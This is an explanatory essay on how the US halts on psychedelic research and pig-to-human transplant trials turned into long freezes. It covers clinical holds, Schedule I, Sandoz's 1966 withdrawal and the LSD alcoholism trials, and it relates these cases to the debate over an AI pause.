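# Psychedelics and xenotransplantation: research halts that turned into decades of inactivity, and what they show about an AI pause

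## What is a class-wide halt, and how can one tell that it has outlived its reason?

A class-wide halt is a formal act that stops research on, or use of, a whole class of technology rather than a single product or study. It may be a law, a regulator's order or a moratorium agreed among scientists. Two medical cases are relevant to how such halts end. In the United States, clinical research with psychedelics (drugs that strongly alter perception and thought, such as LSD, psilocybin and mescaline) nearly stopped in the 1970s, after Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. Xenotransplantation, the transplanting of live animal cells, tissues or organs into people, stalled after October 1997, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped all trials using pig material because a pig virus had infected human cells in the laboratory.

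Such cases matter to the debate over artificial intelligence because some people want an AI pause, a deliberate stop to training or deploying AI systems above some level of capability, and others fear that a pause would never lift. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay that disputes the gloomier forecasts, quotes several people who hold this fear. Scott Alexander puts the chance that a century without advanced AI leaves us dead or in steep decline above 50%. Nora Belrose expects that enforcing a ban would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Past halts should help in judging these fears, but much of that history remains unexamined. AI Impacts, a research group that collects cases of technologies people held back from, lists "recreational drug development" among plausible examples it has not investigated.

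### The legal instruments

Before testing a new drug in people in the United States, the sponsor (the person or organisation that initiates the study and takes responsibility for it) must file an investigational new drug application, or IND, with the FDA. Biological products need an IND too, and these include animal transplants under the *U.S. Public Health Service Guideline on Infectious Disease Issues in Xenotransplantation* from the CDC, the federal agency for disease control. A capsule of psilocybin and a pig kidney therefore require the same kind of application. Under *Investigational New Drug Application* in the eCFR, the government's regularly updated online text of the rules, a trial may begin thirty days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects, so the sponsor doesn't need explicit approval.

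The objection is a clinical hold, an order under section 312.42 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations that a trial may not start or may not continue. No new patients enter during a hold, and those already taking the drug should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their safety. The grounds are fairly specific. For a Phase 1 trial, which is the first in humans and usually has 20 to 80 participants, they include "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", unqualified investigators, a misleading brochure for those investigators, and too little information to judge the risks. In later phases, the FDA may also object that the design cannot meet the study's objectives. Some of the examples in FDA's *IND Application Procedures* are mundane, such as an impurity the sponsor has not characterised well enough, or a plan to dose every subject at once when the product might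 cause an unpredictable acute reaction.

Unless patients face immediate and serious risk, the FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor before imposing a hold. If it does impose one, it must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. The sponsor then answers every cited deficiency in what the rules call a complete response, and the FDA has 30 days to lift or maintain the hold, again with reasons. A sponsor who disagrees can ask for reconsideration. Each hold thus has an exit condition, meaning a statement of what someone must show or do before the halt lifts, but no expiry date. Although the trial could begin without a reply from the FDA, it can't resume until the agency gives notice, so it stays stopped if the FDA's answer is late.

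A hold also applies to a sponsor's application, not to a technology. To stop a whole class, the FDA in effect places every application of that kind on hold at once, and each sponsor can then get its own hold lifted by fixing the deficiencies in its application.

This procedure is newer than much of the history covered here. The FDA codified clinical holds in 1987, two decades after the main LSD trials, in a rule whose preamble is FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. The duty to answer a complete response within 30 days was signed into law on 21 November 1997, according to the Federal Register (1998), about five weeks after the pig-transplant hold began.

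Schedule I works differently. The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules, and U.S. Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024) requires three findings for the strictest: the drug has a high potential for abuse, it has "no currently accepted medical use in treatment in the United States", and it lacks accepted safety for use under medical supervision. Congress put LSD, psilocybin and mescaline in the original Schedule I, where they stay "unless and until amended". To move or remove a drug, the Attorney General must make a formal rule, with an opportunity for a hearing. Any interested party may petition for such a rule. Before removing a drug from the schedules, the Attorney General must obtain a scientific and medical evaluation from the health secretary, who has to deliver it "within a reasonable time". Treaty obligations can require control of a drug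 regardless of the three findings. Nothing in this procedure requires anyone to review an old listing after a set time.

Yet Congress put a halt with an expiry date, or sunset clause, into the same statute. Since 1984 the Attorney General has been able to place a drug in Schedule I temporarily to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The order lapses after two years, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to one year only while proceedings for a permanent listing are under way. Originally the order lasted one year and the extension up to six months, but Congress doubled both limits in 2012.

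The remaining instrument is the moratorium, which a government, a professional body or a group of scientists with no legal powers can declare. When scientists without legal powers request one, it binds only those who choose to follow it. In the summer of 1974 an international group of researchers published an open letter asking colleagues to suspend some work in genetic engineering. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) compares the letter with calls to pause AI and describes it as the first of its kind in the history of science.

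The condition for ending a moratorium may not depend on scientific results. According to the CDC guideline, some participants at a federal workshop in January 1998 thought a national moratorium on xenotransplantation trials might be advantageous until a national advisory committee was operating. No laboratory result could have met that condition, and slow appointments to the committee would have prolonged the halt without any change in the science.

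### Halt and freeze

A halt is an act that takes place on a particular date, while a freeze is a long period with little or no clinical research, whatever its cause. Loose use of the word "ban" confuses the two.

In an invented case, a regulator stops all trials of engineered gut bacteria in 2000, after one patient develops a blood infection, and requires developers to produce a test that detects the bacteria in blood. A laboratory has the test ready in early 2002, and the regulator lifts its order that summer. By then, one of the two companies in the field has gone bankrupt, the other has sold its fermentation plant, and the leading clinician has moved into hospital management. An ordinary tablet now helps most of the patients the bacteria were meant to treat. The next trial enrols its first volunteer in 2013. The halt accounts for only about two years of the thirteen-year freeze, but someone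 who knows only when trials stopped and restarted will report a thirteen-year ban.

That would be wrong, although the order may also be partly responsible for the other eleven years. The bankrupt company might have survived if its trial had continued, or the tablet might have ended work in the field anyway. The dates alone cannot show which is true, so one also has to examine the company's financial records.

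The IND rules cover both kinds of idleness. The FDA may declare an application inactive if all its studies have been on hold for a year or more, or if no subject has entered a study for two years, whether or not there was a hold. It may terminate the application after five inactive years. A sponsor who wants to restart before then must submit a new plan and wait up to 30 days for any objection. An application's inactive status therefore does not show that the FDA ever ordered anything to stop.

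A freeze can even result from a mistaken belief that a halt is in force. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, Maas's essay on what past restraint implies for AI, gives the example of mechanised sawmills in England, which inventors and investors left alone for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas argues that observers easily misread why a technology stopped, and worries mostly that they will see a technology that a government deliberately gave up and conclude that it could never have worked. With psychedelics and pig organs, the greater danger is the opposite error of seeing a rule followed by years of inactivity and attributing all of that inactivity to the rule.

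Accounts differ on how far the halt explains the decades-long gap in psychedelic research. Scientific American's *End the Ban on Psychoactive Drug Research* blames the 1970 Act and parallel treaties for a "de facto ban" and a research hiatus lasting decades. *Rethinking Evidence for Psychedelics in Medicine* (2025), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, cites the historian Matthew Oram, who has shown that the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, a reform of drug-testing law, slowed the work well before scheduling. Katherine Bonson's *Regulation of human research with LSD in the United States (1949-1987)* (2017) likewise finds that many investigators in the 1960s fell short of the new requirements. If Oram and Bonson are right, research began to slow before the halt. It also began to recover while the halt was still in place. The Heritage Foundation (2024) dates a rebirth of psychedelic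 research to the past two decades, and LSD and psilocybin were still in Schedule I in the 2024 edition of the U.S. Code. The listing alone therefore cannot explain the whole gap, though the way officials applied it might explain a good deal.

### Five questions

Five questions help to keep the halt and the freeze apart.

1. What reason did the authority state for the halt?
2. When did evidence answer that reason?
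3. When did the authority lift the rule?
4. When did research resume?
5. What else could explain the gap?

The stated reason for a halt has to come from the order or statute, or from documents of the time, because people can always supply a better reason afterwards. Dates also need to be checked against these sources. The Petrie-Flom Center, for example, retells a popular account in which the Drug Enforcement Administration scheduled LSD in 1968, but the Act that created the schedules came two years later.

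A halt outlives its reason for as long as the rule stays in place after evidence has answered the concern behind it. In the invented example, that is a few months, which is respectable. The eleven years between the lifting of the rule and the next trial are a freeze without a halt. If research resumes while the rule still stands, as it did with psychedelics, the rule was at most a partial barrier, and one has to ask what else changed.

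A shortage of money or supplies, stigma, a rival treatment or an unsolved scientific problem could each produce a decade without research. The best way to check whether a rule was responsible is to look at countries that never adopted it. The more active the field was there, the more the rule explains. This check is difficult for psychedelics because, as Scientific American points out, three United Nations treaties extended similar restrictions to much of the world.

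### Weakened reasons, refuted reasons and new ones

The moment when evidence answered the reason for the halt is the hardest of the five dates and facts to establish. Evidence refutes the reason if it shows that the supposed danger does not exist. Far more often, it only makes the danger look less likely, smaller or easier to control, and the weakened reason may still justify the halt.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose experts first estimate a 1 in 100 chance that a therapy starts an epidemic, and later studies lower the estimate to 1 in 10,000. If the epidemic would kill a million people, the expected toll has fallen a hundredfold, from 10,000 deaths to 100, but a first trial with a few dozen patients is still unlikely to save that many people directly. However, when the CDC guideline appeared, 13 patients died each day in the United States while waiting for a transplant, or about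 4,700 a year, so a trial that brought a working supply of animal organs even slightly closer could be worth considerable risk. People who agree on the virology can therefore still disagree about whether the halt should end.

The kind of reason the authority gave also matters. If the FDA holds a trial because the application contains too little information to assess the risk, the sponsor can supply the information, but if the FDA considers the risk unreasonable, the sponsor needs evidence of a lower risk or a better balance of risk and benefit. Some reasons can't be answered by experiment. For studies not designed to be adequate and well-controlled, the eCFR allows a hold when the FDA's commissioner decides that the work would not be in the public interest.

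A halt can also block the research needed to decide whether to lift it. In July 1997 a federal workshop on cross-species infections concluded that the likelihood of such an infection in transplant recipients was unknown. The participants thought small, well-controlled trials were appropriate, partly because they would help researchers understand the risk. Three months later the FDA stopped the trials that used pig material. To restart them, developers needed detection tests, patient follow-up and better consent forms, all of which they could prepare without treating new patients. Critics of Schedule I complain that psychedelics had no such route, because the drugs needed an accepted medical use to leave the schedule and the restrictions obstructed the trials that might have established one. When lifting a halt depends on the halted activity itself, the lack of an answer after twenty years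 reveals very little about whether the danger was real.

Finally, new reasons for a halt may arise, and some are valid. Under the procedures of FDA's biologics centre, a hold continues if the sponsor's response leaves old deficiencies unresolved or if reviewers find new ones in it. In xenotransplantation, researchers identified more pig viruses capable of infecting humans after the government published its first draft guideline in 1996. A regulator could fairly take those viruses into account.

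Still, an official who would rather not lift a halt can nearly always find one more deficiency. A fair way to assess a reason that emerges during a halt is to record when it emerged and apply the five questions to it separately, starting with whether it would have justified stopping the field if trials had been running at the time. A reason that would not have justified a new halt is only prolonging the existing one.

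## What stopped psychedelic research in the 1960s and 1970s?

Psychiatrists in the United States began giving LSD to patients and volunteers in 1949, and the last of that work ended in 1976. Much of it had stopped before Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, although advocates of psychedelic therapy have mostly blamed his "War on Drugs" for the ending. *Why was early therapeutic research on psychedelic drugs abandoned?* (Hall, 2021) disputes their account. *Prohibited or regulated?* (Oram, 2016), a history based on FDA files and congressional hearings, reports that the number of approved LSD research programmes fell from about 70 to nine in the spring of 1966, when Lyndon Johnson was president. Congress did not pass the Controlled Substances Act until October 1970.

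### Research before federal control

Albert Hofmann, a chemist at the Swiss drug company Sandoz, first made LSD in 1938 and discovered its effect on the mind five years later. Sandoz supplied the drug readily, and psychiatrists wrote about it often. Medical journals had published more than 100 articles on LSD by 1951 and more than 1,000 by 1961, according to *The History of Psychedelics in Psychiatry*. An estimated 40,000 people took the drug in tests between 1950 and 1963, according to the University of Calgary (2016), reporting on Oram's research. They included Cary Grant, and soldiers who didn't know what they were taking.

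Some of the early researchers wanted to produce a temporary "model psychosis" and learn about schizophrenia from it. Others used LSD as an aid to psychotherapy, in two ways. In psycholytic therapy, a patient in something like psychoanalysis took low or medium doses over many sessions, to loosen defences and bring back buried memories. Psychedelic therapy, which Humphry Osmond, Abram Hoffer and Alfred Hubbard developed in Canada in the mid to late 1950s, relied on a single large dose. The therapist spent weeks preparing the patient, usually an alcoholic. On the day, the therapist and a nurse sat with him in a comfortable room with music for the ten to twelve hours the drug lasted, and afterwards the therapist helped him make sense of the experience. Therapists hoped that one overwhelming experience would change how the patient saw his life.

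Canadian researchers gave LSD to chronic alcoholics who had not responded to other treatment, and reported that half of them improved. But studies from this period were small and often had no comparison group, so nobody could say how many of those patients would have improved with the same attention but without LSD.

The law at the time placed few restrictions on testing new drugs. Under a 1938 statute, a manufacturer could send an experimental drug to any qualified researcher who signed a statement that he had adequate facilities and would direct the work himself. Companies abused this freedom to build a market for their drugs before approval. The William S. Merrell Company distributed the sedative thalidomide to American doctors while its FDA application was pending, and an estimated 16,000 patients took the drug before it became clear that it caused severe deformities in babies.

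Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which created the IND and required proof that a drug works before the FDA could approve it for sale. The IND rules took effect on 7 February 1963, and sponsors of drugs already in human research had until 7 June to comply. A sponsor could start research as soon as it filed, rather than waiting thirty days as it must today, but the FDA could terminate the exemption later if the paperwork was poor. The rules applied to every experimental drug in the country, not just LSD.

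### Sandoz as gatekeeper

Shortly before the June deadline, Sandoz filed INDs for LSD and psilocybin. It chose to sponsor only researchers who worked in hospitals and had a grant or authorization from a state agency, the Veterans Administration or the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the main federal funder of psychiatric research. Oram can't establish why, but he suspects Sandoz was reacting to the scandal at Harvard, which dismissed the psychologists Timothy Leary and Richard Alpert that year over the informal drug-taking that had developed around their psychedelic research.

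The FDA nearly stopped the work at this point because its pharmacologists found too little toxicity data in Sandoz's filings and recommended that the agency consider ending the trials. The FDA's Bureau of Medicine let them continue, because the LSD application rested on over 1,000 papers from more than 20 years of research with no deaths or serious side effects. Sandoz began with 17 LSD investigators in 1963 and had about 70 by 1966.

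That growth casts some doubt on the claim that the 1962 law alone stopped the research. The number of researchers who met Sandoz's criteria quadrupled under the new rules. Those who lost out were people in private practice and small independent groups, who had not needed anyone's permission before. It is hard to say how many of them dropped out, because they didn't have to register with anyone until 1963.

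Two investigators tried to sponsor their own LSD research. Harold Abramson, a New York psychiatrist, had worked with LSD since 1951 and still had a supply. To complete an investigational new drug application (IND), he needed data on the drug's chemistry and manufacture, which in practice only Sandoz could provide. Sandoz refused, telling him it meant to remain the only sponsor of LSD in the United States. The FDA had the same data on file but treated it as confidential, so its reviewers could not consider it when assessing Abramson's application, even though they had already allowed 17 other people to use the drug. The agency terminated his IND in July 1965.

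The International Foundation for Advanced Study, in Menlo Park, California, had the same trouble and other problems. Its founder, Myron Stolaroff, was an electrical engineer, and three of its proposed co-investigators had no medical or psychological training. The foundation gave psychedelics to about 350 people and published in mainstream journals. The FDA's reviewer recommended terminating the work in October 1963, but the agency waited until February 1965 to do so, partly out of respect for the foundation's medical director, Charles Savage. By then Savage had left for a post at Spring Grove State Hospital in Maryland, and his replacement was supposed to supervise the California work from New Jersey.

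From the researcher's side, both cases look like persecution, and Stolaroff later recalled that the FDA had halted all LSD research in the country. But neither application would have passed for any other drug. Still, the FDA's confidentiality rule let the manufacturer block everyone else's research, and the whole field now depended on one company's willingness to continue.

### The withdrawal of 1966

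Meanwhile, recreational use of LSD was becoming a national concern. In July 1965 Congress passed the Drug Abuse Control Amendments, the first federal law aimed at LSD and similar drugs. It prohibited making, selling or possessing them outside legitimate commerce and research, with an exception for personal use. It did not directly affect scientists working under an IND.

By late 1965, officials at the FDA and NIMH knew that Sandoz was already planning to withdraw from LSD research. They understood the reason to be commercial, since the company's patent on LSD had expired. On 7 December they met Sandoz to discuss what would happen to the research, including some 20 projects with NIMH grants. One option was for the FDA to approve LSD for sale under very restrictive labelling, but Sandoz was not considering an application. By the end of the meeting, everyone was open to a compromise in which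 Sandoz or another body would act as sponsor and NIMH would pay.

Four months later, on 8 April 1966, Sandoz ended that compromise by telling the FDA that it was withdrawing its sponsorship immediately, this time citing misuse of the drug, bad publicity and a growing black market. Its American medical director wrote that "we can no longer bear the responsibility" for distributing LSD and psilocybin. Both explanations are probably true. Without a patent, Sandoz had little to gain from staying, and the publicity made even a subsidised role unattractive.

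The FDA, NIMH and the Veterans Administration then negotiated to save some of the research. Sandoz recalled the drug from most investigators but let 12 who used it daily continue while they wrote their own INDs. Sandoz topped up their supplies and gave the rest of its stock to NIMH, which became the distributor. Oram gives the following figures for these years.

| Date | LSD research in the United States |
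|---|---|
| 1963 | 17 investigators under Sandoz's IND |
| Early 1966 | About 70 investigators |
| April 1966 | 12 investigators keep their LSD while filing their own INDs |
| May 1966 | Nine programmes |
| 1974 | NIMH stops funding psychedelic research |
| 1976 | The last research ends |

At a Senate hearing in May, Robert Kennedy asked the FDA's commissioner, James Goddard, why research that had been worthwhile six months earlier wasn't worthwhile now. Goddard replied that some of the projects were ending anyway, that the others were free to apply, and that it was up to scientists, not the FDA, to start research. He was right about the law, but his answer was a little complacent, because each investigator now had to do the regulatory work that a drug company had done for all of them.

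The closest thing to a class-wide halt on LSD research in the 1960s was therefore a letter from a manufacturer, Sandoz. Oram sets out to correct the historian Steven Novak, who wrote, wrongly, that Congress cut off nearly all LSD research in 1966. The controversy that produced Congress's 1965 law did, however, help drive Sandoz out. Sandoz stopped supplying LSD and psilocybin worldwide five years before the UN Convention of 1971 spread controls on psychedelics to other countries, so a decline in research abroad in the late 1960s can't simply be attributed to drug laws either.

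### Why a trial of LSD is so hard to blind

The researchers who remained had to show that the treatment worked under the new standard set by the 1962 law, which required "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" for approval. The preferred design was the randomised double-blind trial, in which patients are randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor the staff know who got which until the end. Hope, attention and the natural course of the illness should then affect both groups equally, so any difference between them should come from the drug.

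A large dose of LSD defeats blinding within an hour or so, because patients who see the wallpaper move know they got the drug and those who feel nothing know they didn't. Patients who believe something momentous has happened to them may try harder to stay sober, while those who feel cheated may go back to drinking. Staff who can tell the groups apart may treat them differently or rate the drug group more kindly. All of these errors make the drug look better than it is.

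The obvious remedy is an active placebo, a different drug with noticeable effects. In a Toronto trial comparing LSD with the stimulant ephedrine, therapists still guessed the drug correctly in 19 of 20 cases, according to *Treatment of alcoholism using psychedelic drugs*, an online summary of a 1998 review. Random guessing would do that well about once in 50,000 attempts.

Other investigators used a small dose of LSD as the placebo, typically 25 or 50 micrograms against a full dose of around 500. The small dose gives the comparison group a noticeable effect, but it may also help them, which would bias the results in the opposite direction and make LSD look less effective than it is. The German psychiatrist Hanscarl Leuner used 30 to 200 micrograms in psycholytic therapy, so some of his patients received as treatment the 50 micrograms that others used as a placebo.

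Psychedelic therapists believed that the experience healed patients and the drug merely brought it on. On that view, no placebo could serve as a proper control, because a perfect active placebo would have to reproduce the experience, and therefore the treatment. Oram (2012), in *Efficacy and Enlightenment*, points out that these psychiatrists were the first people required to prove that a form of psychotherapy worked, at a time when no one agreed on how to do it. Practitioners of ordinary talking therapies didn't have to prove anything to the FDA because they used no drug.

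Investigators could preserve blinding somewhat by telling patients very little about the drug. But preparation was a large part of psychedelic therapy, and a patient who doesn't know that he is about to hallucinate may well be terrified, so better blinding meant worse treatment. Several trials took a less harmful precaution and had an outside interviewer, who didn't know which drug a patient had received, assess his drinking months later. This removes the assessor's bias, though the patient still knows which drug he took.

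The FDA's medical director said in 1964 that double-blind placebo trials were preferable but that other studies could qualify, and the agency published no official definition of a well-controlled trial until 1970. Oram finds no clear evidence that the FDA directly pressed LSD researchers to run double-blind placebo trials. However, FDA Commissioner Goddard told Congress in 1966 that there was no substantial evidence for any medical use of LSD. He called the existing data "very crude" and blamed much of the confusion on the lack of an active placebo.

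Sandoz never applied for FDA approval of LSD, although it would have faced a much lower standard of evidence in the 1950s than later. The FDA approved chlorpromazine, the first antipsychotic, in 1954 based on uncontrolled studies. Two million patients had taken it within eight months of its launch, but no well-controlled trial proved that it worked until 1960. LSD had reached American psychiatrists in 1949, five years before the FDA approved chlorpromazine.

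### What the trials for alcoholism found

Between 1963 and 1968, NIMH funded four controlled trials of LSD. All four were prompted by the Canadian reports about alcoholics, though the investigators thought the evidence behind those reports was poor. Three of the trials had negative results.

Leo Hollister's group at the Veterans Administration hospital in Palo Alto gave 72 alcoholic men either 600 micrograms of LSD or a stimulant, dextroamphetamine. The men had a short talk about their drinking beforehand, lay in a comfortable room, and received no psychotherapy. Staff did not tell them the names of the drugs. After two months the LSD group was doing significantly better, although 20 of the 72 men had dropped out of contact. The advantage did not last, and the trial was regarded as a failure for LSD.

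Keith Ditman, in Los Angeles, compared LSD with a stimulant and a tranquilliser, and found that patients on LSD reported no more insight or other supposedly therapeutic experiences than patients on the other drugs. He measured what happened during the session, not whether patients later drank less, so the trial has little bearing on whether LSD can treat alcoholism.

The largest study came from Arnold Ludwig and colleagues at Mendota State Hospital in Wisconsin. They divided 176 men among LSD alone, LSD with psychotherapy, LSD with psychotherapy and hypnosis, and a drug-free session in which the patient sat alone and wrote. None of the LSD groups did better than the men who sat and wrote. Oram calls it probably the most sophisticated LSD trial anyone had designed for alcoholism, but objects that the hypnosis-based therapy was Ludwig's own invention, not the Canadian method. That is a fair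 point about what the trial tested, but it is less persuasive because defenders of a treatment so often blame the investigators' methods after a negative result.

The exception was Spring Grove in Maryland, where therapists followed the Canadian method closely, with about twelve hours of preparation and further sessions afterwards. They gave 90 patients 450 micrograms of LSD and 45 patients 50 micrograms. At six months, independent raters judged 53% of the high-dose group "essentially rehabilitated", against 33% of the low-dose group. At twelve to eighteen months, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

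A meta-analysis published in 2012 gave a more favourable picture of this research, though a psychiatrist reading the results in 1970 could reasonably have concluded that LSD was a disappointment. A meta-analysis combines trials statistically, which helps when each is too small to detect a moderate effect on its own. This one covered six randomised trials with 536 participants, nearly all of them men in hospital for alcoholism. The trials had assigned 325 participants to a full dose of LSD and 211 to a comparison group. They included Hollister's trial, Ludwig's, Spring Grove's and the one in Toronto, where staff had strapped every patient to the bed with a waist belt.

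Five of the six trials reported how many patients clearly improved. At the first follow-up, one to twelve months after discharge, 185 of 315 patients on LSD (59%) had clearly improved, and 73 of 191 in the comparison groups (38%). For each trial, the analysts calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds of improving with LSD (the number who improved divided by the number who didn't) divided by the odds without it. They then averaged these ratios, giving more weight to the more precise trials. The result was 1.96, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.36 to 2.84, where 1 would mean no effect. Adding up the patients from all the trials first would have given about 2.3, but that method can mislead if trials differ in success rate and in how they split patients between groups. About one extra patient improved for every six who received LSD.

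The effect faded over time, with an odds ratio of 1.85 at two to three months, 1.66 at six months and 1.19 at a year. The confidence interval at a year ran from 0.74 to 1.90, so it included the possibility of no effect. Six months of benefit is still respectable for a single dose. The same analysts estimated that the approved drug naltrexone, which patients take every day, helps about one extra patient in nine avoid heavy drinking.

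Sicignano, Hernandez and colleagues searched the literature up to September 2023 for *The impact of psychedelics on patients with alcohol use disorder* and got almost the same odds ratio for LSD, 1.99, but with only three trials their interval was wider, from 1.10 to 3.61. This is hardly independent confirmation, because so few randomised LSD trials exist. Pooling also doesn't solve the blinding problem, because if patients in every trial could tell what they had taken, the average has the same bias. The effect in the 2012 analysis was larger without the two trials that had made no attempt at blinding during the session, which is mildly reassuring.

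On balance, LSD probably helped some alcoholics for some months, which is much less than its early advocates claimed. Their claims did harm because investigators who expected a miracle tended to dismiss the moderate effect they found. Several of these investigators suggested that repeated doses might make the benefit last, but none of the six trials tested this.

### The 1970 Act and the last years in Maryland

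By the time of the Controlled Substances Act, the field had few sponsors and mostly discouraging results. These two facts also largely determined how Congress classified LSD. Justice Department officials thought FDA approval settled whether a drug had an accepted medical use and was safe under supervision. In practice, Schedule I meant a drug that people abused and that no company had got approved. Amphetamine abuse caused a similar outcry in the same years, and the same laws of 1965 and 1970 covered amphetamines, but doctors could still prescribe them because they already had an established medical use.

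The Act did not ban research. A doctor who wanted to study a Schedule I drug still needed an IND, and now also had to register with the Attorney General. The Attorney General had to send each application to the health secretary, who judged the researcher and the proposal. If the secretary approved, the Attorney General could refuse only an applicant who had falsified the application, had a felony conviction involving controlled drugs, or had lost his medical licence. Katherine Bonson's *Regulation of human research with LSD in the United States (1949-1987)* describes human research with hallucinogens as having continued under federal controls since 1949.

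The 1970 statute that outlawed LSD exempted research, and work in Maryland continued for six more years. *Lost Souls Delivered* (Turner 2024), a Harvard dissertation, mistakenly ends its account with LSD outlawed that year for all use, including medical research. Its main argument doesn't depend on this mistake. Turner argues that scientists in the 1960s asked for tighter control of LSD in the hope of keeping it for research, and that politicians believed them when they stressed its dangers to make their case. If Turner is right, researchers' own testimony contributed a good deal to the panic.

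It is harder to establish whether the registration requirement put people off. In a 1972 survey of readers of the newsletter *Behavior Today* who were interested in psychedelics, 81% called government red tape a large obstacle. FDA officials answered that they received few applications because of disillusionment with the drugs, and pointed out that plenty of scientists were studying marijuana, which was also in Schedule I. Both sides had reason to favor their own explanation, and a shortage of applications is consistent with either, since people who expect a miserable process don't apply. The marijuana comparison is better evidence, because it shows that researchers with funding and a question could get through the process.

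Spring Grove's programme, the largest and longest of its kind, lasted until 1976, two years after NIMH stopped funding psychedelic research. Bonson singles out its leader, Albert Kurland, as someone who largely met the post-1962 requirements. In its last years the programme worked with other psychedelics besides LSD. The bibliography kept by Erowid, an online library on psychoactive drugs, lists papers from 1973 to 1977 on DPT and MDA in alcoholics, cancer patients and people with neuroses.

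### How much of the decline came before the Act

Measured by the number of programmes, nearly all the research stopped within weeks, with a fall of 87% from about 70 programmes to nine. But the nine were not a random sample of the 70. Oram argues that the research of the 1960s did not end but changed from many small, loosely run studies into a few formal trials. The publication dates support him, since five of the six randomised trials in the 2012 meta-analysis appeared in 1969 or 1970. The field was therefore producing its best evidence just as Congress was debating Schedule I, so a defender of the popular account could say that the Act came at the worst possible moment.

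The trial results weaken that defence. Most of the new trials looked negative to the people who read them, and funders lose interest in treatments that don't seem to work. In his 2012 article, Oram argues that these research difficulties played "an equal role" with the controversy over recreational use. In a later article, he gives the controversy less weight. He accepts that the 1970 Act may have contributed to the decline of the 1970s, but finds the weak trial results a more convincing explanation. Hall ranks the causes less precisely and describes several acting together, including tighter drug regulation after thalidomide, controlled trials that fell short of the advocates' promises, the loss of Sandoz's supply, and the industry's lack of interest in paying for more trials.

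Hall's version seems the safest, because the causes reinforced one another. A company that expected to sell LSD would have paid for larger trials and might have stayed despite the bad publicity. Stronger results might have attracted such a company, even without a patent on the molecule. We can be fairly confident that the Act did not cause the collapse of 1966, and it probably wasn't the main reason the remaining programmes closed. It may well have mattered more to researchers who hadn't started yet. After 1970, a young psychiatrist curious about LSD needed a second federal approval to study a drug with no commercial sponsor, a poor record in controlled trials and the same legal classification as heroin.

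## Why did the restrictions on psychedelics stay after some of their reasons had weakened?

In March 1967 the geneticist Maimon Cohen and two colleagues reported in *Science* that LSD breaks human chromosomes. They found more breaks in cultured white blood cells exposed to the drug than in untreated cells, and extra breaks in the blood of a psychiatric patient treated with LSD for four years. The number of breaks didn't rise steadily with the dose or the length of exposure, which should have made readers cautious. The press nonetheless turned the finding into a warning that people who tried LSD might have deformed children.

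Four years later, most of the claim that LSD damages chromosomes had been discredited. In April 1971, Norman Dishotsky and three colleagues published *LSD and Genetic Damage* in *Science*, a review that pooled studies of people who had taken the drug. About 14% of those given pure LSD had raised levels of chromosome damage, against about 49% of those who had taken street drugs sold as LSD. Dishotsky's group attributed the damage to drug abuse in general and concluded that pure LSD in moderate doses does not harm chromosomes in the body. They saw no genetic reason to stop controlled research, except during pregnancy.

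The chromosome scare came after the events of 1965 and 1966, so it cannot have triggered them. At most it influenced what followed, such as the federal law of 1968 against possessing LSD and the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. The review appeared six months after that Act, and no official had to respond to it. The three findings that define Schedule I did not include genetic damage. Such damage would count as a risk to public health, one of eight factors officials weigh when scheduling a drug, but they weigh those factors only when someone opens a new proceeding.

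The other reasons remained. People still took street LSD, and some of them arrived in emergency rooms in panic or psychosis. Even supervised use carried some risk. In 1960 the psychiatrist Sidney Cohen surveyed researchers who had given LSD or mescaline to about 5,000 people, and they reported psychotic reactions lasting more than two days in roughly 1 in 1,250 volunteers and 1 in 550 patients. Nobody had met the 1962 drug law's standard for showing that LSD worked as a treatment for any condition. A fair-minded official in 1971 could have kept the listing without the genetic argument.

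### How the listing sustains itself

Unproven efficacy was the reason that mattered most in law, and time alone does not weaken it. Schedules II to V are all for drugs with an accepted medical use, so the Act puts any drug that people abuse and that has no accepted use in Schedule I. This applies to promising drugs that researchers have hardly tested as well as to drugs they have tested and found useless.

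To leave Schedule I, a psychedelic needs an accepted medical use, and showing one normally takes large controlled trials. Each investigator in those trials needs a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) as well as permission from the FDA. The DEA application for a Schedule I drug must describe the particular study, the amount of drug and the security arrangements. Doctors already registered to handle Schedule II drugs, which include cocaine and methamphetamine, do not need the DEA to review each protocol. Researchers must also keep the Schedule I drug locked up and account for every dose. The manufacturer needs its own registration and a production quota, which the DEA sets each year.

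These requirements make trials slower and more expensive, so fewer sponsors attempt them. Without the trials, the drugs still have no accepted medical use, so they stay in Schedule I. Scientific American called this a catch-22 and recommended moving the drugs to Schedule II, which would have made research easier without legalising recreational use.

Complaints about the burden are much easier to find than measurements of it. The same editorial mentions waits of years for approval from regulators and ethics committees, though any trial needs ethics review. It also mentions thousands of dollars in licence fees and tens of thousands to obtain the drugs. Britain, which has a similar class of its own, provides a better measured case. David Nutt of Imperial College London said that 32 months passed between the award of a grant for a small psilocybin trial and the first dose. He put the cost of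 dosing each person at £1,500, and thought £30 would be enough "in a sane world". Few factories make psilocybin to medical standards, and some of that delay would have occurred with any unusual drug.

Congress has since eased the American rules. Under the HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025, a researcher who already holds a Schedule I or II registration can begin some studies 30 days after notifying the DEA. Eligible studies include those with an investigational new drug application or funding from certain federal departments. The change does less for researchers who have neither a registration nor a grant.

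The law always allowed trials, so the restrictions never completely blocked the research that could lead to loosening them. A company that can afford trials may win FDA approval, but its product must then leave Schedule I before doctors can prescribe it. Since 2015, the law has given the Attorney General 90 days to issue a scheduling rule once the FDA has approved a drug and the health department has sent its recommendation.

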